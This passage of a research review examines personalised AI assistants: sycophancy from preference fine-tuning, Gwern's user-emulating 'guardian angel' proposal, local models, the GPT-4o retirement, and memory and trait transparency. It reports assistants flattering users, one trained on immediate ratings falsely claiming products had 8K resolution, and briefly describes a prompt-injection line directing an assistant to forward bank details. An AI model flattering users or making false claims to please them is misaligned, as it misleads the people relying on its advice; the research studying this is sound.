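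The order in which the models were listed affected the simulated users far more than the real participants. In their own conversations, the simulated users ranked the model listed first as best 44.9 per cent of the time and the one listed last 7.2 per cent. Real participants slightly preferred the model listed last, ranking it best 28.6 per cent of the time.

Simulated users favoured stock debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while real people also brought up abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and recent news. On the ten-point scale, simulated users scored 3.41 for sycophancy towards the model and real people 1.18. When a real person became more sycophantic, a fine-tuned model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply. The person then responded to the model in the same way, but the effect was weaker. The model became less sycophantic when a simulated user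 became more sycophantic, so a developer who relied on simulated users would have missed the mutual escalation seen with real people.

Simulated judgements may also have exaggerated the benefit of individual data. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate the PRISM participants and compare P-DPO with ordinary DPO. A version of P-DPO with no written information about users, like the one in PRISM-X, won 51 per cent of 76 comparisons and 65 per cent of 256 in a larger set, with ties counted as wins for both sides. When real participants in PRISM-X picked one of the two fine-tuned models as their favourite after the opening message, they picked the individually tuned one about 53 per cent of the time.

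Kirk and colleagues used a simple form of simulation with an older model, and newer methods may do better.

### Short-term ratings and later costs

PRISM-X measured what people preferred and how models behaved, but not reliance or dependence. Participants had no decisions to make using a model's advice, and the study did not check whether they came back to a model later. The nearest evidence concerns attention during a session of about an hour. Participants spoke first to the individually tuned model more often than to the generic one (odds 14 per cent higher, p = 0.042) and engaged with it more. The pooled model had no such advantage.

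The evidence that fine-tuning could increase dependence is indirect. Fine-tuning made models more relationship-seeking, and in the four-week trial, relationship-seeking models increased attachment and self-reported reliance. No study has followed both steps in the same people. The two experiments also measured relationship-seeking differently, so it is unclear whether a rise of 0.63 points would affect attachment.

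Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested more directly whether training on immediate ratings can harm users. They built a shopping assistant that had access to the features of several products, while the customer, played by a language model, was given only its own needs, such as a television with 8K resolution. They trained two versions of the assistant with DPO. For one version, the simulated customer compared the assistant's answers straight after the conversation, and for the other, after learning more about how the purchase had turned out.

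The researchers then tested the assistants on 200 people, who rated the service before and after finding out whether their purchase met their needs.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

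People could not tell at first which version of the assistant had served them better. The version trained on immediate feedback, for example, falsely told a customer that two products had 8K resolution. A customer who buys a product because of such a claim is relying too much on the assistant. Both versions used the same algorithm, so the difference came from the timing of the feedback. The assistant was not personalised, but using P-DPO with one person's immediate ratings would also reward answers that please the user at the time, even if they are false.

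No trial on the preprint server arXiv appears to measure reliance on a model fine-tuned for its individual user, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest experiments tailor the assistant by other means, such as the memories and profiles tested by Akbulut and colleagues or the highlighted passages used by Qin and colleagues. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), 176 people did professional writing tasks, and half received suggestions in a style based on a sample of their own writing. Compared with people who received generic suggestions, their work contained 5 percentage points more AI text, and they rated their sense of ownership of it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale. Qin and colleagues found the opposite effect on ownership, so even these experiments are a poor guide to the effects of fine-tuned models.

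A direct test could randomly assign each person a model with either their own embedding or a stranger's, include some bad advice, and count how often people follow it over several weeks.

### Training a model to challenge its user

One reply to these concerns is that Ruth can choose what to reward, since DPO does not inherently favour flattery. If she consistently picks the answer that points out a flaw in her reasoning, the model will learn to point out flaws.

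A person's choices may not reflect what they want from an AI. When PRISM participants described the AI they wanted, honesty, factual accuracy and a range of viewpoints came up repeatedly, yet in PRISM-X people rated more sycophantic conversations higher. Someone may sincerely want criticism and still prefer the kinder answer after a night shift. Because P-DPO learns only from the choice, it would train the model towards the kinder answer.

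Ruth would also have to reward criticism only when it was right. If she always picked the harsher answer, that preference would be too simple, as with the empty summaries, and the model might learn to object to everything, including her good decisions. Her training examples would need to include cases where she was right and the better answer agreed with her. She might struggle to identify those cases, since she would often be asking because she didn't know whether she was right.

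Later feedback could help with this. Ruth might rate advice about changing careers after a term in the classroom, when she knew more about whether it had been sound. But a single rating would take months, and she would never see how the other choice would have turned out. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating outcomes. Their method requires the simulation to be independent of what the assistant told the user, so that the assistant can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes. This is fairly easy for a television, whose resolution is in a product list, but a simulation of Ruth's happiness as a teacher would be mostly guesswork.

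Training a model on one person's preferences can also damage the abilities it needs to give useful criticism. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that could already recognise safe and well-reasoned answers and trained it further on individual users' preferences. On the two artificial datasets, it became better at predicting those preferences, but its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20 per cent. On the dataset of real people's choices, where users mostly agreed, the scores barely changed. A developer could limit the damage by keeping some shared training, as P-DPO does with its generic embedding, or by adding examples that experts had judged. Either method would give Ruth less control over the result.

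Even accurate feedback about outcomes would not prevent skill dependence, because an assistant that wrote all of Ruth's reports well would keep getting high ratings. To discourage dependence, the training signal would have to include how well she wrote reports without the assistant.

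## Personal models that users own and run themselves

A company that fine-tunes a model for one person can still change or withdraw it. Some writers propose that users control their own models instead, deciding what the models learn and how long to keep them. Users would not need to run the models at home, and Gwern, who makes the most detailed proposal, advises against it.

### A model that emulates its user

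In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when someone acting for another person (the agent) has different interests from that person (the principal). Gwern argues that chatbots create this problem because the companies behind them want to sell subscriptions and advertising, and ultimately to replace workers. A "guardian angel" would reduce the problem by resembling its user as closely as possible. It would predict what the user would say or choose, and act on that prediction.

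The fine-tuned models in PRISM-X learned from the answers people picked. A guardian angel would learn mostly from what its user writes, in six steps:

1. The developer chooses a model that can write in many different voices. Gwern thinks that standard chatbot training makes a model's writing uniform and hard to redirect.
2. The user supplies emails, chat logs, notes and other writing. Gwern's own collection comes to about a gigabyte of text.
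3. A model adds summaries, paraphrases, and questions and answers about this material. Models often fail to recall a fact they met in only one form during training, so the variations help.
4. The developer trains the model on all of this, mixed with a little general text so that it keeps its other abilities.
5. Training continues as the user writes more, a technique called dynamic evaluation.
6. When the model is uncertain what the user would want, it asks, and then trains on the answer.

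Steps 4 and 5 use the same method that produces language models in the first place. For each token the user wrote, the software calculates a loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it:

loss = −log P(the token the user wrote, given the text before it)

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose Ruth writes "Please tell me plainly", and the model had given "plainly" a probability of 0.05, which is a loss of 3.00. If the adjustment raises the probability to 0.20, the loss falls to 1.61. Unlike a stored memory, the adjustment changes the model itself.

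For step 6, Gwern suggests training several copies of the model and comparing their predictions. If they all predict that Ruth would turn down an extra shift, the system can decline it for her. If they disagree, it asks her. This resembles DAgger, a method for teaching a machine by imitation. The learner acts, and an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches, so the learner gets corrections for its own mistakes, which recordings of the expert alone would not contain.

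Gwern expects the questions to become rarer, until the user answers only a few hard ones a day. Gwern treats engagement as something to reduce, whereas companies often want people to spend more time with their products. The reason is that each question shows the model still has something to learn.

The system would log all this material, and the developer could use the log to train a replacement when a better base model appeared. Gwern planned to explore a first prototype in summer 2026, and the proposal reports no results. The long-term target is a hundredfold increase in productivity, from less than one good essay a month to between one and three a day.

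### Whether a copy of the user can protect the user

Gwern also wants guardian angels to screen messages for scams, propaganda and attacks on the model. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document or email that an assistant will read. A hidden line might tell Ruth's assistant to forward her bank details. Gwern argues that a general chatbot is vulnerable because it serves everybody, and almost any request could be legitimate for some user. A model trained to act as Ruth would treat the line as text she was reading and, like her, would not obey it. Gwern presents this as speculation, and nobody has yet tested it on a guardian angel.

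Even if the method works, a model that copies Ruth may copy her weaknesses. Gwern makes the proposal partly because of a great-aunt who no longer trusted herself to recognise telephone scams, so her daughter screened her calls. A faithful emulation of the great-aunt would have been no safer than she was, whereas the daughter could help because her judgement was different.

Gwern answers that the model should share its user's values but do better work, for example by spending more computation on each decision. However, predicting Ruth's mistakes lowers the training loss just as predicting her values does, so the developer would need some other way to tell them apart.

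Unlike training on ratings, emulation does not directly reward flattery. But a model that reasons like Ruth will tend to reach her conclusions. If she treats it as a second opinion, its agreement could make her more confident without giving her new evidence.

Another objection is that users would let the model think for them. Gwern replies that a guardian angel must amplify its user and never simply replace them. The user would still decide what is worth doing, answer the hardest questions and review the results. At three essays a day, Gwern would have about 160 minutes to read, criticise and check each one. An experienced writer might do this well and could keep their skills, but someone who had used such a model since school might never have written enough to learn how to judge its essays.

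A guardian angel could also keep representing its user as they used to be. Once the model writes most of Ruth's messages, most new text in her name is the model's prediction of what she would say. Training on that text would reinforce the model's existing picture of her. Her corrections and her answers to direct questions would counteract this, but only if she noticed that she had changed and said so.

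### Present values or better ones

People also want to change themselves. Lang (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, considers how a personalised adviser should respond to this in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*. Lang gives three reasons to prefer such advisers to generic ones built around a fixed creed, such as utilitarianism or Calvinism.

First, a personalised adviser can start from whatever its user values, whereas people have little reason to choose a utilitarian adviser unless they already lean towards utilitarianism. Second, many decisions depend on the details of a person's life. General principles about autonomy are not enough to decide how to care for a dying parent. Third, a personalised adviser can change with its user, while a generic one will keep defending the same doctrine.

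Lang imagines an adviser with two models of its user. One, the digital duplicate, represents the person as they are, and the other represents the person they want to be. The adviser gives the advice it predicts will bring the first closer to the second. A guardian angel would have no separate model of the ideal self, although Gwern says it should help users develop their ideals.

The difficulty arises when users reject the adviser's account of their ideals. Suppose Ruth says in January that she wants to teach. In May, after a lesson goes badly, she says that teaching never mattered to her. There are three possible explanations:

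- The adviser misunderstood her in January.
- She has changed her mind.
- She still wants to teach and is making excuses because the lesson hurt. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia, or weakness of will.

The Anchoring Problem is the adviser's choice between keeping to Ruth's January goal and accepting what she says in May. Keeping to the January goal, which Lang calls dropping anchor, may hold her to an ambition she has outgrown. But if the adviser accepts what she says in May, which Lang calls chasing the horizon, it may help her abandon an important goal after one bad day.

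Lang's solution is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user question each other and both must give reasons. The adviser might ask Ruth what she felt after the lesson, or whether she had ever persisted with something that seemed too hard. It would require stronger reasons for a sudden, major change than for a small one with an obvious cause. If Ruth felt she had let herself down, that would suggest akrasia, while a feeling that the old goal belonged to someone else would suggest a real change. If the evidence remained unclear, the adviser would wait and leave its models of her unchanged.

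These signs can mislead. Lang's example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes it is wrong. An adviser that took Huck's guilt as proof of weakness would have urged him to turn Jim in. Lang therefore presumes that a person's considered values are right, but lets other feelings count against them.

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz, whom Lang quotes, objects that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". On this view, Ruth makes herself someone who values teaching partly by choosing to become a teacher, and a prediction cannot do that for her. Lang agrees that the adviser must leave the decision to the user, and argues that co-reasoning does so. The objection is stronger against a guardian angel, which would act without asking whenever it was confident of the answer.

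Lang also worries about interference. If Ruth thinks the adviser understands her better than she understands herself, she may accept a false description of herself and then start to act in ways that fit it. Lang suggests that advisers should by default state facts as neutrally as they can, and points out that friends and advertisers already influence what people value. But friends rarely have a complete record of someone's doubts. Lang says that constant use and social isolation, among other things, would increase the risk of interference.

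Such an adviser might make a bad person worse, though Lang expects that its close questioning would tend to weaken bad values, because they survive self-examination less well than good ones. No such system exists, so this is only a hope. Current models would have to change considerably to provide that questioning, since Jain and colleagues found that several of them became more agreeable when they had a profile of the user.

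### Home hardware and hosted models

Gwern thinks that guardian angels should run on secure rented servers rather than in users' homes. Homes have limited electricity and unreliable internet, thieves and relatives can get at the computer, and most people do not want to maintain a server. Encryption would prevent the hosting company from reading the user's data. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as reading it, and keeping several copies of the model multiplies that again, so Gwern suggests designing for a cost of more than $1,000 a month at 2026 prices.

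Users would still depend somewhat on the company hosting the model, because it could raise its price or close. A user who kept the log could train a new model elsewhere if another company offered a similar service. Gwern suggests that the first such company could publish most or all of its software, which would make this easier.

*Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (Raffel, 2025) argues for running models locally. (The post is dated June 2025 but links to a test from April 2026, so the year is probably wrong.) Raffel, a computer scientist, worries that AI companies will take much of the money that now goes to workers, and that users have no say when a company withdraws a model they rely on. Local models would give people more control, but an employer could still replace a worker with one. Raffel therefore wants each person to have a model fine-tuned on their own voice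 and tastes. If people could use the "Colin model" only by working with Colin, it would make Colin more valuable. Raffel acknowledges that this depends on preventing theft, and it presumably also depends on employers not demanding a copy.

Raffel accepts that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best hosted ones, perhaps by about six months, but argues that users need a model that is good enough, which may not have to be the best. On one index of model ability, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which can run on a high-end laptop, scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

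In *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) tested how closely local assistants can match cloud-based ones. They first replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model carry out tasks on a user's computer. Accuracy fell sharply on PinchBench, a test of personal-assistant tasks, and on GAIA, which requires longer chains of reasoning. They then ran the same small model in their own system, OpenJarvis.

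| Setup | PinchBench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 96.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B in OpenClaw | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B in OpenJarvis | 88.4% | 41.5% |

The share of the loss that OpenJarvis recovered on PinchBench was:

(88.4 − 62.3) ÷ (96.0 − 62.3) = 0.77

On GAIA it was 0.57. The model was the same in both cases, so much of the original loss came from software whose instructions, tool descriptions and settings suited Claude. OpenJarvis lets developers adjust each of these separately. It can also search for improvements automatically, using a hosted model to read records of the local model's failures and propose changes. The system keeps a change only if it fixes the targeted kind of failure without lowering performance on any other kind by more than one percentage point.

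Across eight sets of tasks, the best local model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 80.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 83.5 per cent. Qwen3.5-122B has 122 billion weights, so at one byte per weight it needs about 122 gigabytes of memory just to load, far more than most home computers have. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that local models cost about 800 times less per query, but that figure compares only usage fees and leaves out hardware and electricity.

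The results weaken the objection that home hardware isn't powerful enough, at least for people who can afford good equipment. They do not show that a home computer could support a guardian angel, which would have to train continually as well as answer queries. The automatic search also sends some records to a hosted model, although the finished assistant runs without one.

### Why people run their own models

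In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and closely analysed 134 of the most discussed. They use that number in their main description of the sample, but give it as 124 elsewhere.

Members wanted control and reliability. One complained that a company had changed its model without notice and broken their work. Members also wanted privacy, and one who used language models in therapy needed to keep patients' information on local hardware. Others liked to experiment without paying for each query. One calculated that processing eight billion tokens had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted service.

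Some members wanted models without the usual restrictions, for horror stories or erotic role-play. They called companies' safety filters paternalistic and preferred to set their own standards.

The main deterrents were difficult installation and weaker performance, especially in languages other than English. Savings also depended on heavy use. One member estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to break even with paying for OpenAI's models.

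These are the views of enthusiasts in the forum's busiest discussions, and both the models and the software have improved since January 2025. Lee and colleagues did not ask how much members relied on their models, but they found that members were trying to escape a company's control, which is different from trying to use AI less.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users who depend on a supplier's model can lose access to it if the supplier withdraws it. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it for paying subscribers after protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

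On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used earlier feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was, because 0.1 per cent of 100 million users is still 100,000 people. Also, if the total includes people on free plans, many of the users in that total could not have chosen GPT-4o.

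Business and education customers kept access to GPT-4o in custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, so anyone who had moved to it for its improved personality had to move again.

Small (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people had signed a petition to save GPT-4o. One woman told the BBC that she had cried over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest movement. About 13 per cent expressed practical dependence, for example because the writer had built a business process around the model, and 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment. Of the 192 posts that expressed practical dependence, 93 (48 per cent) also expressed attachment.

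People who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users, so these figures do not measure how common either kind of dependence is. But they show that one company's decision can affect both kinds at once. Losing a supplier is more painful for a user who is emotionally dependent, and a user who has tuned their work to one model also loses the effort that took.

It is less clear whether the newer models were colder. In *Fortune*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) linked the anger partly to the replacement's cooler personality. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored 2,100 answers to emotionally difficult conversations and found no significant difference in empathy between GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini (p = 0.115). But it did not test GPT-5.2, the model most people had moved to, according to OpenAI. Users may also have missed a particular style that an empathy score does not capture.

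Exporting saved memories to another service would not have solved the problem, because the memories do not contain the model. Some campaigners concluded that they needed the weights. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, one of them asked OpenAI in October 2026 to release GPT-4o's weights without its training data or methods, comparing this to handing over a finished dish without the recipe. At the time, developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), from the marketing site Digital Matters, gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for that access.

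Users have also complained about the retirement of other models. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) described another round of complaints in November, from users who considered GPT-6.2 inferior to the model it was replacing.

### Which kinds of dependence local running could reduce

The strongest argument for running a model locally is that it makes users less dependent on suppliers. Ruth would still depend on companies for newer models, and Raffel worries that the few rich firms behind the best open-weight models may stop releasing them. Ruth would also need to make backups and repair her own equipment.

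Running the model locally could also reduce outside influence, because a company could not insert advertisements into Ruth's conversations or adjust the model to keep her talking. The weights would still reflect the developer's choices, however, and she could not easily detect them. She could also make the model more sycophantic by fine-tuning it on the answers she liked, as training on people's choices did in PRISM-X.

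Running the model on her own machine seems less likely to change how far Ruth follows its advice, because the same model with the same input gives much the same answers wherever it runs. It could still have an indirect effect, for instance if she told a private model more about herself or trusted it more because it was hers. Neither Saad-Falcon and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues measured this. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same model and interface and vary only whether the model ran on the participant's own machine.

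The nearest evidence comes from people who had customised hosted assistants. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, surveyed 169 people in the US and UK who had set up an assistant with lasting instructions or a character of their own. Most used OpenAI's products. Practical help motivated 83 per cent of participants, and emotional support or companionship motivated 40 per cent.

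Many users described their assistant as something they had made. One was excited "to build something that is mine from the ground up", and another compared watching the assistant to watching children succeed. Some felt closer to it, used it more, or felt responsible for maintaining it. A few worried about dependence, including one who had begun to think of asking the AI before coming up with something to do on their own. Others saw the assistant only as a more convenient tool.

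The study relied on self-reports and had no comparison group, so people who already felt attached to an assistant may have been more likely to customise it. Skjuve and colleagues also describe an experiment by Song and colleagues (2024), in which people who had customised an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving of its mistakes. That could encourage overreliance if people forgave errors they should have learned from.

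Participants felt this ownership even though a company controlled the model and could withdraw it. Skjuve and colleagues call the risk pseudo-autonomy, an illusion of control over a powerful system. A local model would give users more real control. It might also strengthen their attachment, since they would have chosen and installed the model and perhaps trained it, but the survey data cannot establish whether it does.

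Easy access could also deepen emotional dependence. A local model works without an internet connection and has no monthly fee or usage limit. If Ruth turns to it after every shift, she has fewer interruptions that might have led her to talk to a friend instead.

She would also lose safeguards. Raffel notes that open-weight models are easier to misuse because they lack the separate safety filters that companies run, and because users can train the restrictions away. These gaps could also affect a user in distress, since a hosted service can try to detect a crisis, restrict children's use or withdraw a model that appears to be causing harm. According to Small, OpenAI was facing several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o when it retired the model. If thousands of people had held their own copies, OpenAI could not have withdrawn them. But companies' safeguards often fail, and those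 lawsuits concern a hosted model, so how much protection she would lose depends on how well the particular company protects its users.

Running an assistant locally would probably not change skill dependence much. If Ruth's assistant writes all her reports, she gets no more practice when it runs on her laptop. She might learn to install and adjust models, as many members of r/LocalLLaMA have, but that would not help her write a report on her own. She might even give a more private and reliable assistant work she had been keeping back, such as notes about patients.

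However, running the model herself would let Ruth set limits that a company might not offer. She could have it ask for her own draft before it helped with a report, or stop answering after midnight. One participant in the survey had made an assistant colder to feel more in control, and others had asked for more criticism. Nineteen per cent wanted an assistant that would push back, although one of them found that the model kept agreeing regardless of its instructions. Ruth could retrain a local model to disagree, but she could also undo any of these limits on a night when she wanted comfort.

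## Showing users what the assistant knows and how it influences them

Ruth might own the computer that runs her assistant and still not know what it has recorded about her, or why it keeps suggesting that she teach. Transparency could tell her, but the word covers four different things:

- Stored memories: she can read an entry about the quarrel with her ward manager.
- Inferred traits: a panel shows that the model is treating her as someone with little money, although she never mentioned her income.
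- Explanations: the assistant gives reasons for advising her to resign.
- Warnings of influence: a label tells her that a reply is flattering her or playing on her fears.

Any of these could make Ruth more careful. If she saw the entry about the quarrel, she might discount advice based on it. But an assistant that shows its workings also looks honest, so she might follow more of its advice, including bad advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice.

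Trust can also rise without becoming better placed. One check is to compare how often people accept right and wrong answers:

gap = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose Ruth accepts 60 per cent of an assistant's right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. If the assistant's openness reassures her and she accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, she trusts it more, but the gap is still 20 points and she overrelies more often. If she instead accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, the gap is 60 points, and her trust matches the assistant's quality much better.

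### A dashboard of inferred traits

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot with a side panel that showed the model's apparent estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The panel updated during the conversation. The chatbot ran on Meta's Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model whose activations the researchers could read.

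They read the activations with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a trait from a model's internal numbers. Training a probe requires conversations with users whose traits are known, so the researchers had language models play users of different kinds and produced 13,900 conversations. After the user's last message they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the 5,120 activations at its final token. Each probe then learned a weight for every activation:

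probability that the user is an older adult = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

Here the x values are the activations, the w values are the weights, and σ is the logistic function, which converts the sum into a probability. A sum of 2, for example, gives a probability of 88 per cent. Each category had its own probe, and the best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time on conversations not used in training.

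Users could also change the estimate. If someone pinned "male", the software added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations in ten of the model's layers and generated the answer again. Kirk and colleagues used the same kind of steering to make models friendlier. Chen and colleagues tested it by asking 30 questions for each trait and steering the model towards opposite users, such as an adolescent and an older adult. GPT-4 matched the answers to the intended users in 93 to 100 per cent of cases. Some changes were harmful. For example, the model first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

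Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, then asked the chatbot about a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain version, a version with the dashboard, and a version with both the dashboard and its controls. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time. Over whole conversations, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent).

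Many participants used the controls to see what other people would be told. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, but got an eight-day one after he lowered the socioeconomic setting. He also kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed why. Three other participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had described them correctly, and those who uncovered stereotypes often trusted it less. Their trust therefore responded to evidence, but mainly to evidence of how accurately the chatbot described them. A model could estimate Ruth's age and education perfectly and still give her the wrong notice period. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the dashboard led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Participants wanted to keep the dashboard and rated their wish to see the estimates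 at 6.11 out of 7, although five found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred.

### Whether the dashboard shows what the model uses

A probe's accuracy may come from the words in a conversation rather than from the model's representation of the user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained simple classifiers on short sequences of text from the same artificial conversations, without using the model's activations. They were right 92 to 98 per cent of the time, about as often as the probes. The role-played users had made their traits obvious, so the probes could hardly have outperformed the classifiers. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents these traits.

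The steering results are stronger evidence, because changing the activations changed the answers. But the software pushed the activations hard in one direction, and the model may not use that direction when nobody intervenes. Ruth could see a correct estimate of her income on such a dashboard and wrongly assume that it explained the advice she got.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) applied a similar idea to the chatbot's own personality. Eighty people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before talking to it, 42 of them saw a chart predicting traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy from the model's activations. They found the chart helpful (5.98 out of 7) and reported more trust in their chatbot than the control group did (5.60 against 5.13, p = 0.042). But they revised their instructions no more often, ended up with similar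 chatbots and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour.

This looks like merely higher trust, though the evidence is thin. Trust did not grow significantly more in one group than in the other during the session, so some of the difference may have existed from the start. In the researchers' own checks, the chart also tracked empathy well but the tendency to make things up poorly.

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a more ambitious dashboard, Latent Mirror, which would let users inspect and edit what a model had inferred about them from months or years of conversation. It remains an idea, and its designers would have to address Garg's objection before users could treat what it shows as the reasons for a model's answer.

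### What ChatGPT had saved about its users

Stored memories are easier to show than inferred traits because they are already text. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT. The data came from 80 regular users, 65 of whom had saved memories. They had requested their data under the GDPR, the European data protection law, and donated it.

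Only 84 entries, or 4 per cent, followed a request to remember something, and ChatGPT created the other 96 per cent without being asked. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased differently.

They used GPT-4o to classify the contents. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28 per cent of entries. It put 7 per cent in the law's specially protected categories, mostly health, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. These shares are approximate, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time. It also found psychological information in 52 per cent of entries, most often a wish, preference or goal, and here it agreed with the annotators 93 per cent of the time. One entry recorded that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice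 because they had little money and limited access to their doctors.

Dash and colleagues describe 84 per cent of the ChatGPT memories they studied as directly grounded in what users had written, but that figure measures overlapping words. When GPT-4o assessed the memories by meaning, it rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as reasonable inferences and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the last group may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have. Others went slightly beyond what the user had written, as when someone asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that they liked Nirvana.

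Ruth could use such a list to find and delete errors, but it would not show her which entry had shaped a particular answer. Dash and colleagues did not test whether seeing the entries changed how much people relied on ChatGPT, so the effect of this kind of transparency on overreliance is unknown.

They also propose software that steps in earlier, warning users when a message could lead to a sensitive memory and suggesting another wording. For example, it rewords "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. In their tests, more than 94 per cent of the reworded messages avoided linking the sensitive information to the user.

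### Feeling in control

When an assistant acts for its users, they may want to influence how it uses their information as well as see that information. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people use an agent that spoke for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Participants gave the researchers some personal information and marked what the group should not learn.

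One version of the agent had all this information, a privacy-aware version had only what the participant was willing to share, and a third had none. Participants were also given different levels of control over the agent's messages. Some approved every message, some approved none, and for a third group the agent paused only when a detector flagged a message as sensitive.

Among people who approved every message, the privacy-aware agent earned more trust than the one with full access (coefficient 0.88). Pausing at flagged messages also helped. Compared with approving everything, it raised trust in the full-access agent by 0.49 and people's sense of control by 0.48. Each additional point of perceived control went with 0.42 more trust, so the part of the effect that ran through perceived control was:

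0.48 × 0.42 = 0.20

The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.01 to 0.39. The researchers did not randomise the feeling of control itself, so this step of the calculation is correlational.

People who approved every message had more actual control than those who saw only the flagged ones, yet they felt less in control. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for approval tire people. Feeling in control also did not guarantee that people noticed mistakes. When the agent had full access, only 62.7 per cent of participants overall recognised that it had revealed something they had marked as private. The share was 68 per cent among those who saw only flagged messages and 62 per cent among those who approved every message. If these figures cover all 50 people in each group, as the overall percentage implies, the difference is three people.

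The detector rarely raised a false alarm but missed about 16 per cent of the disclosures. A user who felt safe because the agent had not paused would have been wrong in those cases. The experiment measured trust in an agent that handles private information. Participants had no advice to accept or reject, so the experiment shows how control can raise trust but not how that increase in trust affects overreliance.

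### Explanations and expressions of doubt

Researchers have tested much more directly whether explanations reduce overreliance, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results conflict. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People overrelied less when answers cited sources or when they could spot contradictions in the explanations of wrong answers. But few people check the sources an assistant offers, and a citation can raise trust even when it barely supports the claim.

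*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. High school graduates judged whether answers from the model DeepSeek R1 to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems were right, and earned a bonus for correct judgements. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

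The paper reports how many right answers people accepted and how many of their judgements were correct. Since half the answers were wrong, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers accepted:

wrong answers accepted = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × correct judgements

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
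| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 12 points |
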